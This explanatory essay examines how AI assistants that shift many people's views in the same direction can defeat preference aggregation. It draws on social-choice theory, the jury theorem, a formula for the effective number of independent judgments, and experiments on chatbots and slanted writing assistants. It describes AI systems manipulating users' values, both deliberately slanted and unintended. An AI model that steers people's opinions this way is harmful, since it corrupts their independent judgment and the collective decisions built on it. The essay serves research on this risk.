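# Keeping Human Judgments Independent So That Preference Aggregation Still Works

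## What aggregation is meant to do and why it needs independent judgment

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences or value judgments into one result, which is used to guide a decision or an AI system. Elections are a familiar example. Markets do something similar, but they give more say to people with more money. The theory goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and economists and philosophers now call it social choice. Since the early 2000s, several writers on AI have proposed that a powerful AI system should take its values from such a combination instead of from the company or government that built it.

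Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups together several of these proposals for aggregating people's values. In "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI system observes people's existing values and works out what they would value if they were as intelligent as the system itself. Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. When Baum wrote, few working systems that aggregate values existed, and those were used mainly for research. He identifies three motives for aggregating values. Designers may not want to impose their own values on others, may want to leave ethical questions to society at large, or may believe that an AI system will do better if it takes in many people's values.

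That last belief is appealing partly because averaging shrinks the effect of individual errors. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults must choose between a park and a parking garage for an empty lot. Each resident scores the park from 0 to 100, and the town builds it if the average is above 50. A contractor who wants the garage uses flattery and false stories to lower one resident's score by 50 points. The town's average falls by only 0.05 points. In a town of 10,000, it would fall by 0.005. The dilution argument is that one person with distorted values has almost no effect on the average if enough other people are included. The argument even covers a town full of misled people, provided they are misled in different directions, because a resident fooled by the contractor offsets one fooled by a landscape gardener who wants the park.

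Now suppose every resident asks the same AI assistant about the lot, and its answers favor the garage just enough to take five points off each score. The average falls by five points, which is a hundred times the effect of the one resident whose score fell by fifty, and it would fall by just as much in a city of ten million. The usual precautions against bad data, such as taking the median or throwing out extreme scores, protect a result against a few wild answers. They don't help here because all the scores have moved together and none stands out.

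Correlated value corruption is this kind of distortion. A shared influence bends many people's values in the same direction, so combining those values does not cancel the distortion. The common shift is the part of the change that the influence produces in everyone exposed to it. It is most likely to change the decision when opinion is already close to balanced. If the park had an average of 80, a shift of five points would make no difference. An influence can do harm even if it does not reach everyone equally. Partial correlation does less damage, and statisticians can calculate how much.

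### Why powerful AI might distort values

The idea that AI could damage the values it is supposed to serve owes much to Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to online AI safety forums, who called a group of related worries "human safety problems." Dai starts from the premise that many known faults of AI systems probably have counterparts in people. A machine-learning system that performs well on familiar inputs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones (distributional shift), and an attacker can construct inputs that fool it (adversarial examples). Human values also took shape in a narrow range of circumstances. A designer who assumes that people are safe and builds an AI system that defers to them may have failed to examine the human half of the combined system.

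*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists several ways this could go wrong, including novelty, the corrupting effect of power that AI grants, and manipulation, whether intended or not. Unintended manipulation is the less obvious kind. An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what a person likes best will try many options, and it may find one that is irresistible without being good, as the designers of some video games already have. When asked for help with a moral question, it may produce an argument that is very persuasive but wrong. Intentional manipulation requires only an owner who would gain from changing what other people want.

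Some of these cases threaten aggregation more than others. If people's values simply give erratic answers in strange new situations, the errors will differ from person to person, and averaging will remove much of them. Averaging fails when something pushes people's judgments in the same direction, as an addictive product or a persuasive false argument does, and one source delivers it to a large population. AI assistants fit that description better than most earlier influences, since a small number of models answer a very large number of people. Experiments are needed to measure how far they already move opinion.

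Some AI safety researchers doubt the comparison between people and brittle software. People can reason explicitly and notice when a gut reaction makes no sense, and they have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. This is a good reason to doubt that human values will collapse at the first novelty. It is a weaker reason to think they will withstand deliberate persuasion, because intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction, and people are good at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. Other critics hold that a person's deepest values are largely genetic and that only the values people profess change with their surroundings. Even if they are right, ballots and surveys record what people profess, so the aggregate result would still change.

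It is still unclear how serious all this is. Dai has asked for empirical evidence of how large a problem human safety is, and his case so far is an argument from analogy with a few historical examples.

### Where corruption enters the process

Baum writes that any aggregation scheme depends on three choices, and someone can skew the result through each of them. The first is standing, or who counts, which might include all adults, future generations or animals. The second is measurement, or how the system learns what each of them values, for instance by ballot, by survey or by watching what they do. The third is the rule that combines the individual values into one, which Baum calls aggregation in a narrow sense. Examples include "one person, one vote" and giving extra weight to people who care more.

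In the town, the contractor could change standing by persuading the council to let only car owners vote. He could change measurement by writing a questionnaire that asks whether residents prefer safe parking or a magnet for crime. He could also draw voting districts so that park supporters win one by a large margin and narrowly lose the rest. Baum's own examples are harsher. A faction that cannot change the rules can kill the people who disagree with it, and a system designed to follow the values of everyone alive would then follow the faction's values. Baum notes that genocide has already left Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, with a smaller share in any worldwide total.

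Value corruption belongs under measurement. The assistant that tilts toward the garage doesn't change the electoral roll, the ballot paper or the count, and every resident honestly reports what they now want, so an auditor who checked the procedure would find nothing wrong. Baum also puts propaganda and forced "re-education" under measurement, along with ethics teaching and open debate, which change what people value too but which most of us welcome. He comes close to the correlated case when he considers giving standing to AI systems. If one type of system were mass-produced, a single attack could alter the values of many voters at once.

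Baum defines manipulation as an action that makes the social choice more desirable to whoever carries it out. His account needs extending because correlated value corruption can happen without a manipulator. For example, a company with no opinion about parks or garages could train its assistant to be agreeable and cause a common shift that nobody planned or gains from.

### Three purposes, and what independence means for each

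Whether a common shift counts as damage depends on what the town wanted from its vote. List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* begins with a long-running dispute among political theorists over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. Fairness here covers two aims, representing what people want and making a decision legitimate, and a shared influence affects them differently.

One aim of aggregation is to get the right answer. Before building anything, the town might ask a thousand residents how many cars a garage would attract on a weekday. There is a true answer that nobody knows, and the town wants to get close to it. Theorists of this use of voting judge a procedure only by how often it gets the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this standard external, and respect for the participants is not the aim. Independence here means that, once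 the facts of the question are fixed, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. If the answer is 300 cars and most residents say something near 300, their answers are similar because they are all tracking the same fact, which is no cause for concern. But if they all relied on one faulty traffic survey, learning that one neighbor guessed 200 too high would be a good reason to expect the same of the next.

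People who live in the same town and read the same news are never independent in the everyday sense of having nothing in common. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions*, distinguish four notions of independence, and which one fits depends on factors such as the evidence people all see. In a later review, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. If residents share a good traffic survey, for instance, each of them guesses better, but any flaw in the survey affects every guess.

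Representation works differently, because what people want is itself the thing to find out. When the town asks whether residents would rather have a park, no fact about traffic or soil settles the question. If 900 of them want one, perhaps because they all have small children and no gardens, their agreement is the result, and there is no reason to discount it for being correlated. A shared influence on people does damage only when it distorts their answers. Error here means the gap between what a person expresses and what that person would want without the distortion, and judgments are independent when these errors are uncorrelated across people.

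One objection is that there is no such gap, because a person's values are themselves the standard and so cannot be mistaken. This objection is strong for settled values that someone has lived with for years. It is weaker for a preference that appeared last week, after an hour with a persuasive assistant, and that would vanish if the person learned how it arose. Still, nobody can directly observe what a person would want without the distortion, so every attempt to measure this kind of corruption has to use a proxy.

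Finally, legitimacy concerns the people who lose. A resident who wanted the park can accept the garage because she had the same say as everyone else and her neighbors made up their own minds. Independence here is closer to freedom from control. If an outsider steers several hundred people and so casts, in effect, several hundred votes, she can object even if the garage would have won anyway. Corrupted aggregation can also be worse than none, because it can make a decision look legitimate when it isn't. Authoritarian rulers hold sham elections for the appearance of consent, and Baum warns that AI designers could use a rigged measure of society's values the same way. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of his paper from the institute he directs, includes a picture of the ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria,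 which has a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

An AI system that follows aggregated values will often serve more than one of these purposes at once, and a method that helps with one may hurt another. Giving less weight to residents who all read the same survey could improve the estimate of traffic. But the same rule would reduce people's influence in the vote on the park because they agreed with their neighbors.

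### Shared reasons and shared corruption

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 residents vote for the garage after consulting the assistant. It may have shown each of them an engineer's report that the lot floods every spring, or it may have told each of them made-up stories about crime in parks. The ballots and the correlation among them would be the same in both cases. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish people who agree because they heard the same good argument from people who agree because they were manipulated in the same way.

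If the lot had been dry, there would have been no flood report and the residents would not have changed their minds, but the crime stories would have worked just as well in a town with perfectly safe parks. A useful test is whether the influence would have pushed the same way if the facts had been different. The test is harder to apply when the assistant truthfully mentions the flooding but leaves out that a drain would fix it cheaply. It helps little with pure questions of value, such as how much the town owes to residents not yet born, because there are no facts to check. Even an honest argument misleads everyone who accepts it if it turns out to be mistaken.

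Baum meets the same difficulty when he tries to separate good manipulations from bad ones. He counts a manipulation as good if the existing process of social choice supports it, if it improves the specification of standing, measurement or aggregation (as the women's suffrage movement did), or if an ethical theory that does not rest on social choice approves of it. He also insists that designers cannot get this standard from the aggregate itself, because the standard helps determine the aggregate. In the town, for example, asking the 800 whether their change of mind was healthy would mean relying on the very judgment that is in doubt.

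Developers can also easily measure whether an AI system changes people's minds, but to train one that protects people's minds, they must first be able to tell manipulation from useful discussion. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that a real defense against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and when it makes progress, and that this could take at least several decades. If that is right, any defense available sooner will have to work without a full definition of corruption.

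Baum's list of responses includes giving up on aggregated values or using them only for decisions where they can do little harm. Four other proposals would keep preference aggregation and try to protect the judgments that go into it. Diversity across AI models and providers would mean that different people use systems with different leanings, so no single slant reaches everybody. Recording people's preferences before they encounter AI output that could influence their judgment would provide a baseline to compare later judgments with or to hold an AI system to. Weighting judgments by estimated independence would reduce the influence of those that seem to share errors with many others. Limits on training AI to persuade would stop developers from rewarding a system for changing what people believe or want.

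## How correlation limits what a large crowd can correct

The mathematical case for trusting large groups goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, somewhat above one half, and the members' choices are independent of one another. Under these conditions, a majority vote among an odd number of members, which rules out ties, is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

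A large crowd can be accurate even when its members are very poor judges. If each person votes independently and is right only 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98%. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 51% as the group grows, and any share over half wins.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a national electorate is almost infallible, which is untenable even as an approximation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The independence condition is the first to fail, and it can fail even when voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote by secret ballot will still tend to be wrong together if they heard the same witness or sat in the same hot room. So will a thousand people who each consult the same AI assistant and never discuss the question with anyone.

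### How many independent people a crowd is worth

For averages, a short formula gives the cost of correlation. Let each person's error have the same variance, s² (the average squared error, if errors average out to zero). Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, so that 0 means one person's error is no guide to another's and 1 means that all the errors rise and fall in step. The variance of the sum of n errors has n terms of size s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

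s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m people would have variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judgments, which is how many fully independent judgments would average out error as well as the correlated group does:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 9.9 independent ones, and a million count as just under 10. The number of pairs grows with the square of the crowd's size, so the shared part of the error soon far exceeds the rest.

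| People | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The surprising results are in the left-hand columns. A correlation of 0.01 is so weak that a researcher comparing a few pairs of people would never notice it, yet it makes a million people equivalent to only a hundred independent ones.

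The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who studied decision makers consulting several experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They derived it for estimates with jointly normal errors and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu restate the formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and credit it to them. The result was unexpected enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) set out to supply an intuition for it in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*.

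*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) examines a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023, with 38 participants in a typical quarter. For forecasts of economic growth at the shortest horizon, the correlation between errors was 0.80, which made 38 forecasters worth about 1.2 independent ones. For inflation, the correlation was 0.58, which made them worth about 1.7. Going from one growth forecaster to five cut the average squared error by 16%, and going from five to fifteen cut it by less than another three percentage points.

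A high r does not show that anyone has tampered with people's judgment. Nobody corrupted these forecasters, yet recessions tend to take all of them by surprise. No panel of economists in late 2019 could have predicted the pandemic by averaging its forecasts.

It is also easy to put the wrong correlation into the formula. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which experts' opinions correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Good experts' opinions agree partly because they track the same facts. The r in the formula is instead the correlation between errors, which researchers can compute only if they know the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for value judgments, which will be a problem for any defense that relies on estimating r.

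A crowd can also raise its effective number without becoming more accurate. Suppose each person's error has a shared part with variance 40 and a private part with variance 360, so that r = 40/400 = 0.1. If everyone becomes sloppier and the private variance rises to 760, the correlation falls to 0.05 and the ceiling on the effective number doubles from 10 to 20, but the average of even an infinite crowd still has an error variance of 40. The effective number measures a crowd's accuracy relative to that of its typical member, so it can rise because the members have become less accurate. A lower correlation makes a large crowd more accurate only if the shared variance has fallen.

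In real crowds, some people rely on a common source much more than others do. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds for a plain average in this case, as long as r is the average covariance between pairs divided by the average variance. They also note that when all pairs are equally correlated, the plain average is the best possible weighting, so reweighting cannot raise the ceiling. When correlations are unequal, reweighting can help a lot. Suppose that in a crowd of 1,000, half share errors at r = 0.4 and the other half are fully independent. The plain average of all 1,000 is only as accurate as the average of about 9.9 independent people. Averaging the independent half alone gives the accuracy of 500, but this requires identifying who is in that half.

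### The running example

Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy, such as a charge for driving into the city center, from 0 to 100. Without outside influence, their mean rating would be 50, with a standard deviation of 20. An AI assistant leads 70% of them to rate the policy 10 points higher than they otherwise would and doesn't affect the other 30%.

The mean moves by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, to 57. Sampling error is the typical distance between the mean of a random sample and the mean of the whole population. For 1,000 people, it is 20 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.6 points. Adding people shrinks only the sampling error, which falls to 0.2 with 10,000 people and 0.02 with a million, while the common shift stays at 7. The two are about equal in a group of eight, and in any larger group the assistant is the larger source of error.

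Large samples also make the distorted result look more trustworthy. A pollster who surveyed the 1,000 people would report 57 with a margin of error of about 1.3 points, and would confidently rule out the uninfluenced figure of 50. With a sample of only 25, the margin would be about 8 points, so the pollster could not rule out 50.

The effect in the example is a bias on a single question, but over many questions it makes people's errors correlated, so the formula above applies. Suppose the assistant gives its opinion on hundreds of policies, is as likely to push ratings down as up, and each time moves a random 70% of people by 10 points. If you learn that one person rated a policy too high, you have some reason to expect the same of the next person. Two people have a 49% chance of both being affected, so the covariance of their errors is 0.49 × 10² = 49. Each person's error has a variance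 of 400 + 0.7 × 10² = 470. The correlation is 49/470, or about 0.10, and the effective number for the 1,000 people is about 9.5.

If the assistant raises ratings by the same amount on every question, the usual measure of correlation will not detect it, because statisticians normally subtract the average error before they correlate what is left. Diebold and colleagues assume that errors average zero, and Broomell and Budescu assume that judges are unbiased. An analyst who applied their methods unchanged could find zero correlation in a population whose ratings averaged seven points too high on every question. To detect a constant shift, the analyst needs an outside standard, such as the truth or a record of what people thought beforehand.

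### Which facts to hold fixed

Judgments count as independent only with the facts of the question held fixed, and everything depends on which facts those are.

Competent people's opinions are correlated simply because they all tend toward the truth. Most versions of the jury theorem therefore assume only that votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If you know that a defendant is innocent, knowing one juror's vote should not help you predict another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this holds only if the truth is the only thing that influences more than one juror. In their example, sunny weather makes jurors see the good in people. Even if you know that the defendant is innocent, a first vote of "innocent" suggests that the sun is out, and therefore that the second juror will be lenient too. Shared evidence also correlates votes. In Dietrich and List's model, the votes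 of jurors who all look at the same body of evidence are independent given that evidence, but not given the truth alone.

Suppose we hold fixed the correct answer and everything that influences more than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann call independence under these conditions problem-conditional independence. It holds whenever the jurors do not influence one another, except in some unusual cases where the opinions or their private causes help to determine the truth. In the running example, we hold fixed the assistant's slant and who heard it. Each person's remaining error is then private, and a large crowd averages it away almost perfectly. But the crowd's average still settles around 57, because averaging does not remove the shared slant.

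Conditioning on more facts therefore restores independence but removes the assurance that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If every witness lies, jurors who judge that testimony independently are each likely to be wrong, and a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this to replace Condorcet's theorem. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with some probability above one half, and hard ones, on which each person is wrong with that same probability. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy. If misleading evidence makes a fifth of problems hard, no group, however large, has more than an 80% chance of being right.

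Larger groups still do better than smaller ones in this version, provided easy problems outnumber hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that they do, because a person who was usually wrong about yes-or-no questions would eventually notice and start reversing her answers. This is reasonable for jurors or doctors who later find out whether they were right, but the argument gives little support on questions of value, where people get no such feedback.

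They also point out that a large crowd can be less accurate than one person. Suppose 60% of problems are easy, so that each person gets them right 99% of the time, and the other 40% are slightly misleading, so that each person gets them right 45% of the time. One person is right on about 77% of all problems. A huge crowd is right on only 60%, because aggregation corrects the rare errors on the easy problems but turns the slight shared tendency to err on the misleading ones into certain error.

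### The ceiling on a majority vote

The effective number describes averages, but correlation also puts a ceiling on the accuracy of majority votes. Suppose that on 30% of questions everyone follows the same source, which is right 40% of the time. On the other 70%, people judge independently, and each is better than chance. An infinitely large crowd gets all of the independently judged questions right, by Condorcet's theorem, but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

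Even a moderately sized crowd gets close to this limit. If people are right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves, a group of 11 is right on about 65% of all questions and a group of 101 on about 81%. Beyond that, adding more people gains almost nothing. Improving the source helps more. If it were right 90% of the time, the limit would be 97%. Halving the share of questions on which people follow it would instead raise the limit to 91%.

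Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy in this example. When people judge for themselves, they split about 60 to 40, and the majority in a large crowd is nearly always right. When they all follow the source, the vote is unanimous but wrong more often than right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make a related point about asking several AI systems the same question. If ten advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all ten will be wrong together about six times in a million. Correlated errors can make that far more common, and a user cannot tell from the answers alone whether a unanimous panel is right.

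In practice, usually only some people follow a source on a given question. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, a paper by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues for the 2026 conference on Scalable Uncertainty Management (SUM), analyzes this case. Each person first ranks the possible answers privately. An AI system then announces its own ranking, and each person either adopts the AI's first choice, with some fixed probability, or keeps their own. The answer with the most first choices wins. The mathematics uses only the top choice in each ranking.

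The outcome turns on two quantities. One is the copying rate, c. The other is the crowd's private advantage, g, which is how much more likely the average person is to favor the true answer than any given wrong one before hearing from the AI. The guarantee that Karge and colleagues prove requires that

(1 − c)g > c

The left side is the crowd's remaining advantage when the copiers are excluded, and the right side is the share of votes that the copiers add to a wrong answer when the AI makes a mistake. If g is 0.3, the condition holds for copying rates up to about 23%. Below that rate, a large enough crowd gets the right answer even when the AI is wrong, but at higher rates a large crowd is right only when the AI is.

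Suppose people copy the source that was right 40% of the time as often as before, on 30% of questions, but each person copies it on a different random 30%. Each individual is still 54% accurate, but the large crowd's accuracy falls from 82% to 40%. With two options and people who are privately right 60% of the time, g is 0.2 and the threshold is about 17%, so there are enough copiers to decide every vote. At a copying rate of 15%, the crowd's accuracy would have been close to 100%. A majority vote can therefore withstand a moderate amount of shared influence without losing accuracy, then fail abruptly when that influence passes the threshold. An average has no such threshold, and each additional person whom the assistant shifts moves it a little further.

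Karge and colleagues also argue that moderate AI influence can help a crowd, but their example doesn't prove it. In the example, 50 people choose among three answers with g = 0.3, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The crowd's probability of success is at least 78.9% with no copying and at least 82.7% with a copying rate of 5%. Both figures are lower bounds, and a higher lower bound doesn't prove that the probability itself is higher. A direct approximation puts both probabilities near 99%, with hardly any difference between them, so the threshold is the more useful result.

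The condition assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's own, which is doubtful if both learned from the same material. It also assumes that people are equally likely to copy the AI whether or not they were already right, which may not hold. If those who knew the answer kept it and only the unsure deferred, the crowd could tolerate more copying than the condition allows.

### Experiments on social influence

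Experiments can check whether people who know more hold out longer, and the answer matters a great deal. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the harm from influence. In groups of twelve, 144 students answered six factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime figures. They gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the group's average estimate, some saw every member's estimate, and a control group saw nothing.

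When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the collective error did not improve. The truth also tended to fall near the edge of the narrower range, where an outside observer would be less likely to look for it, and the students grew more confident without becoming more accurate. This finding is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because the main damage was to the diversity of answers and to the students' sense of how much they knew. The groups were also small.

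Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more favorable result with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants in groups of 40 made numerical estimates and revised them twice. In one condition, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of four others. In another, one person at the center was visible to all the rest. In the evenly connected groups, estimates became more similar and the group average became more accurate, because people who were further from the truth revised more and the average moved toward those who had been close to begin with. This pattern would make the copying model's conclusion less pessimistic. In the centralized groups, the average moved toward whatever the central person believed, and error was more likely to grow.

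Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) then tested questions where party loyalty distorts people's answers. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Democrats exchanged estimates only with Democrats and Republicans only with Republicans. Both sides became more accurate and the gap between them narrowed, although one might expect such groups to become less accurate.

The two lines of research conflict less than their titles imply. Influence always made people more alike, but its effect on accuracy depended on who moved toward whom. These findings are fairly favorable to communication among citizens, and a preference aggregation scheme that banned it to protect independence would probably do harm. They are less reassuring about a single AI assistant that answers everybody, because it occupies the position of the person at the center and, unlike a human participant, need not revise its answer after hearing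 from the others. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so none shows that people with sounder values are harder to sway.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a persuader in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collecting 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the prepared sessions, people's accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. When two copies of the system argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. A weighted vote among several human judges did better still, rising from 46% to 65%. The same AI model still influenced everyone in a debate group, but it argued for both answers, which gave the better argument some chance to win.

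Another way to use AI is to count its judgment as a vote without showing it to the people deciding. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) have one person and one AI system decide separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. On six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, this beat a majority vote of three people by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. In their simulations, the advantage over both the human majority and the AI alone disappeared when the people and the AI tended to make the same choices. Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from copying it on the question at hand, but it doesn't remove the influence of what they had already absorbed from AI systems.

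## Evidence that AI moves many people's views in the same direction

A shared influence can measurably move a population's average view, reduce the spread of views around that average, or make people's views move together from one question to the next. Writers on AI often call all three "convergence" or "homogenization", which hides the differences between them. If an assistant adds five points to everyone's rating of a policy, the average rises by five points and the spread stays the same. If it draws everyone halfway toward the existing average, the spread halves but the average doesn't move, so a decision based on the average stays the same.

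People's views moving together is what lowers the effective number of judgments, and it is the hardest of the three to measure directly. Suppose an assistant typically shifts average opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, up on some policies and down on others, while each person's views also drift for private reasons with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between two people's changes is then 9/(9 + 225), or about 0.04. This shared movement is much easier to detect in averages than in pairs of people, because in a sample of 1,000 the private drift nearly cancels and the 3-point shifts remain. A study can therefore show that people moved together without calculating a correlation, if it finds average shifts that differ reliably from question to question.

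It also matters whether a study records what people think or only what they write. An assistant that rewrites a citizen's letter to the council can change the opinion in the letter without changing the citizen's own.

### Ordinary conversations about policy

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on everyday chatbots. In the study, 4,088 people in the United States each rated proposals on one of twelve topics, including voting rules, energy, taxes and chatbot design. About three quarters of them then discussed their topic with one of six AI models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. Afterward everyone rated the same proposals again on a scale from 0 to 10.

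According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only instruction for the policy conversations was to keep their name and maker secret, so they were not told to persuade anyone. Participants read that the conversation was a chance to explore their own views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These two averages overstate the models' influence because they count movement in either direction and include random variation from answering the same question twice. Still, the conversations shifted views significantly more than chatting about travel did, but less than in experiments where researchers instruct a model to persuade.

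Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each of the 65 proposals with the change in earlier deliberative polls. These polls aim to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and gives its views again. Across proposals, the shifts after talking to a chatbot tended to go the same way as the shifts after deliberation. The relationship was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such relationship.

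Hewitt and colleagues' main result implies that people's views moved together to some degree. If each participant had changed their views for purely private reasons, the average changes would have been noise and could not have tracked the polls. The paper does not report a correlation between people, and we can't tell from the published averages how strong it was.

The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations. This increase was significant by itself but not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 points. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbots did not narrow it. A researcher who looked only for a loss of diversity would have missed the common shift and concluded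 that these chatbots did not harm independence.

The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. However, with six models and twelve topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Samples that small can rule out large differences between models but not modest ones.

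### Why the shift could be an improvement

The match with deliberative polls suggests that chatbots, like deliberation, may give people relevant facts and arguments they lacked. If so, the participants resemble the residents who turned against the park after reading a sound report about flooding. Their views became more correlated because they learned the same things, and combining those views would give a better result than before.

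The earlier test for corruption was whether an influence would have pushed the same way if the facts had been different. Deliberation does fairly well on that test, since the experts on each side have good reason to bring up facts that help them. If a chatbot moves opinion the way deliberation does, that is some evidence that it does well too, but not conclusive evidence, because different processes can produce the same result. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this. A model could persuade people with a one-sided case for a conclusion that a balanced discussion would also have favored, and it would be just as persuasive when the conclusion was wrong.

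Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard. Their organizers have to choose the briefing materials and experts, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do so from a neutral standpoint. If the organizers share an outlook with the people who write most of the text that models learn from, that outlook could partly explain why chatbots and polls agree. The relationship also holds on average across many proposals, so chatbots could still push people away from the view they would reach by deliberating on the particular proposal their town is voting on.

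On balance, the result suggests that the shared shift in people's views on the policy questions it covers was more likely an improvement than a corruption. It is less informative about questions that facts do little to settle, such as how much to sacrifice for future generations.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In experiments on writing assistants, by contrast, the AI has a known slant. The best-known early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others with one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistant's slant showed up both in the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and in the attitudes the writers reported in a survey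 afterward.

The survey is the more important half of the result because people gave different answers even when the assistant was no longer writing for them. Accepting a slanted sentence is weaker evidence of a changed view, since people might do it to save typing, without believing what it says.

Some of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments with a total of 2,582 people, first described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing in education and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, both in their writing and in a survey afterward. The effect was stronger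 than when people only read similar suggestions as static text, so taking part in the writing seems to add to the effect of the information itself.

Most participants did not realize that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them. Warning them before or after the task made no difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This is evidence against relying on people to notice the influence and correct for it.

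*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews and observation of people at work, may explain why AI influences people's views so effectively through writing. It describes how people who receive an assistant's suggestions as they type evaluate and develop those suggestions instead of searching their own memories for ideas. Many writers who would otherwise have drawn on different memories therefore start from much the same list of ideas, and their judgments can become correlated even if each of them considers every suggestion carefully.

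Just reading an AI's answer can change a person's stated opinion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), researchers arranged for half of the participants' initial opinions to agree with the AI's stance. After participants read the AI's response, agreement rose to 65.2%. If an assistant gave everyone the same stance on a question that split them 50–50, and they responded as people did in this experiment, the split would become roughly 65–35.

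*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often people defer to AI. Participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and on 0.3% where it agreed. If a crowd copied the AI at that rate on a question with two options, its members would need to be privately right at least 74% of the time to outvote the AI when it was wrong, by the condition for majority votes in the previous section. People may hold on to their moral views more firmly than to a quick judgment about faces.

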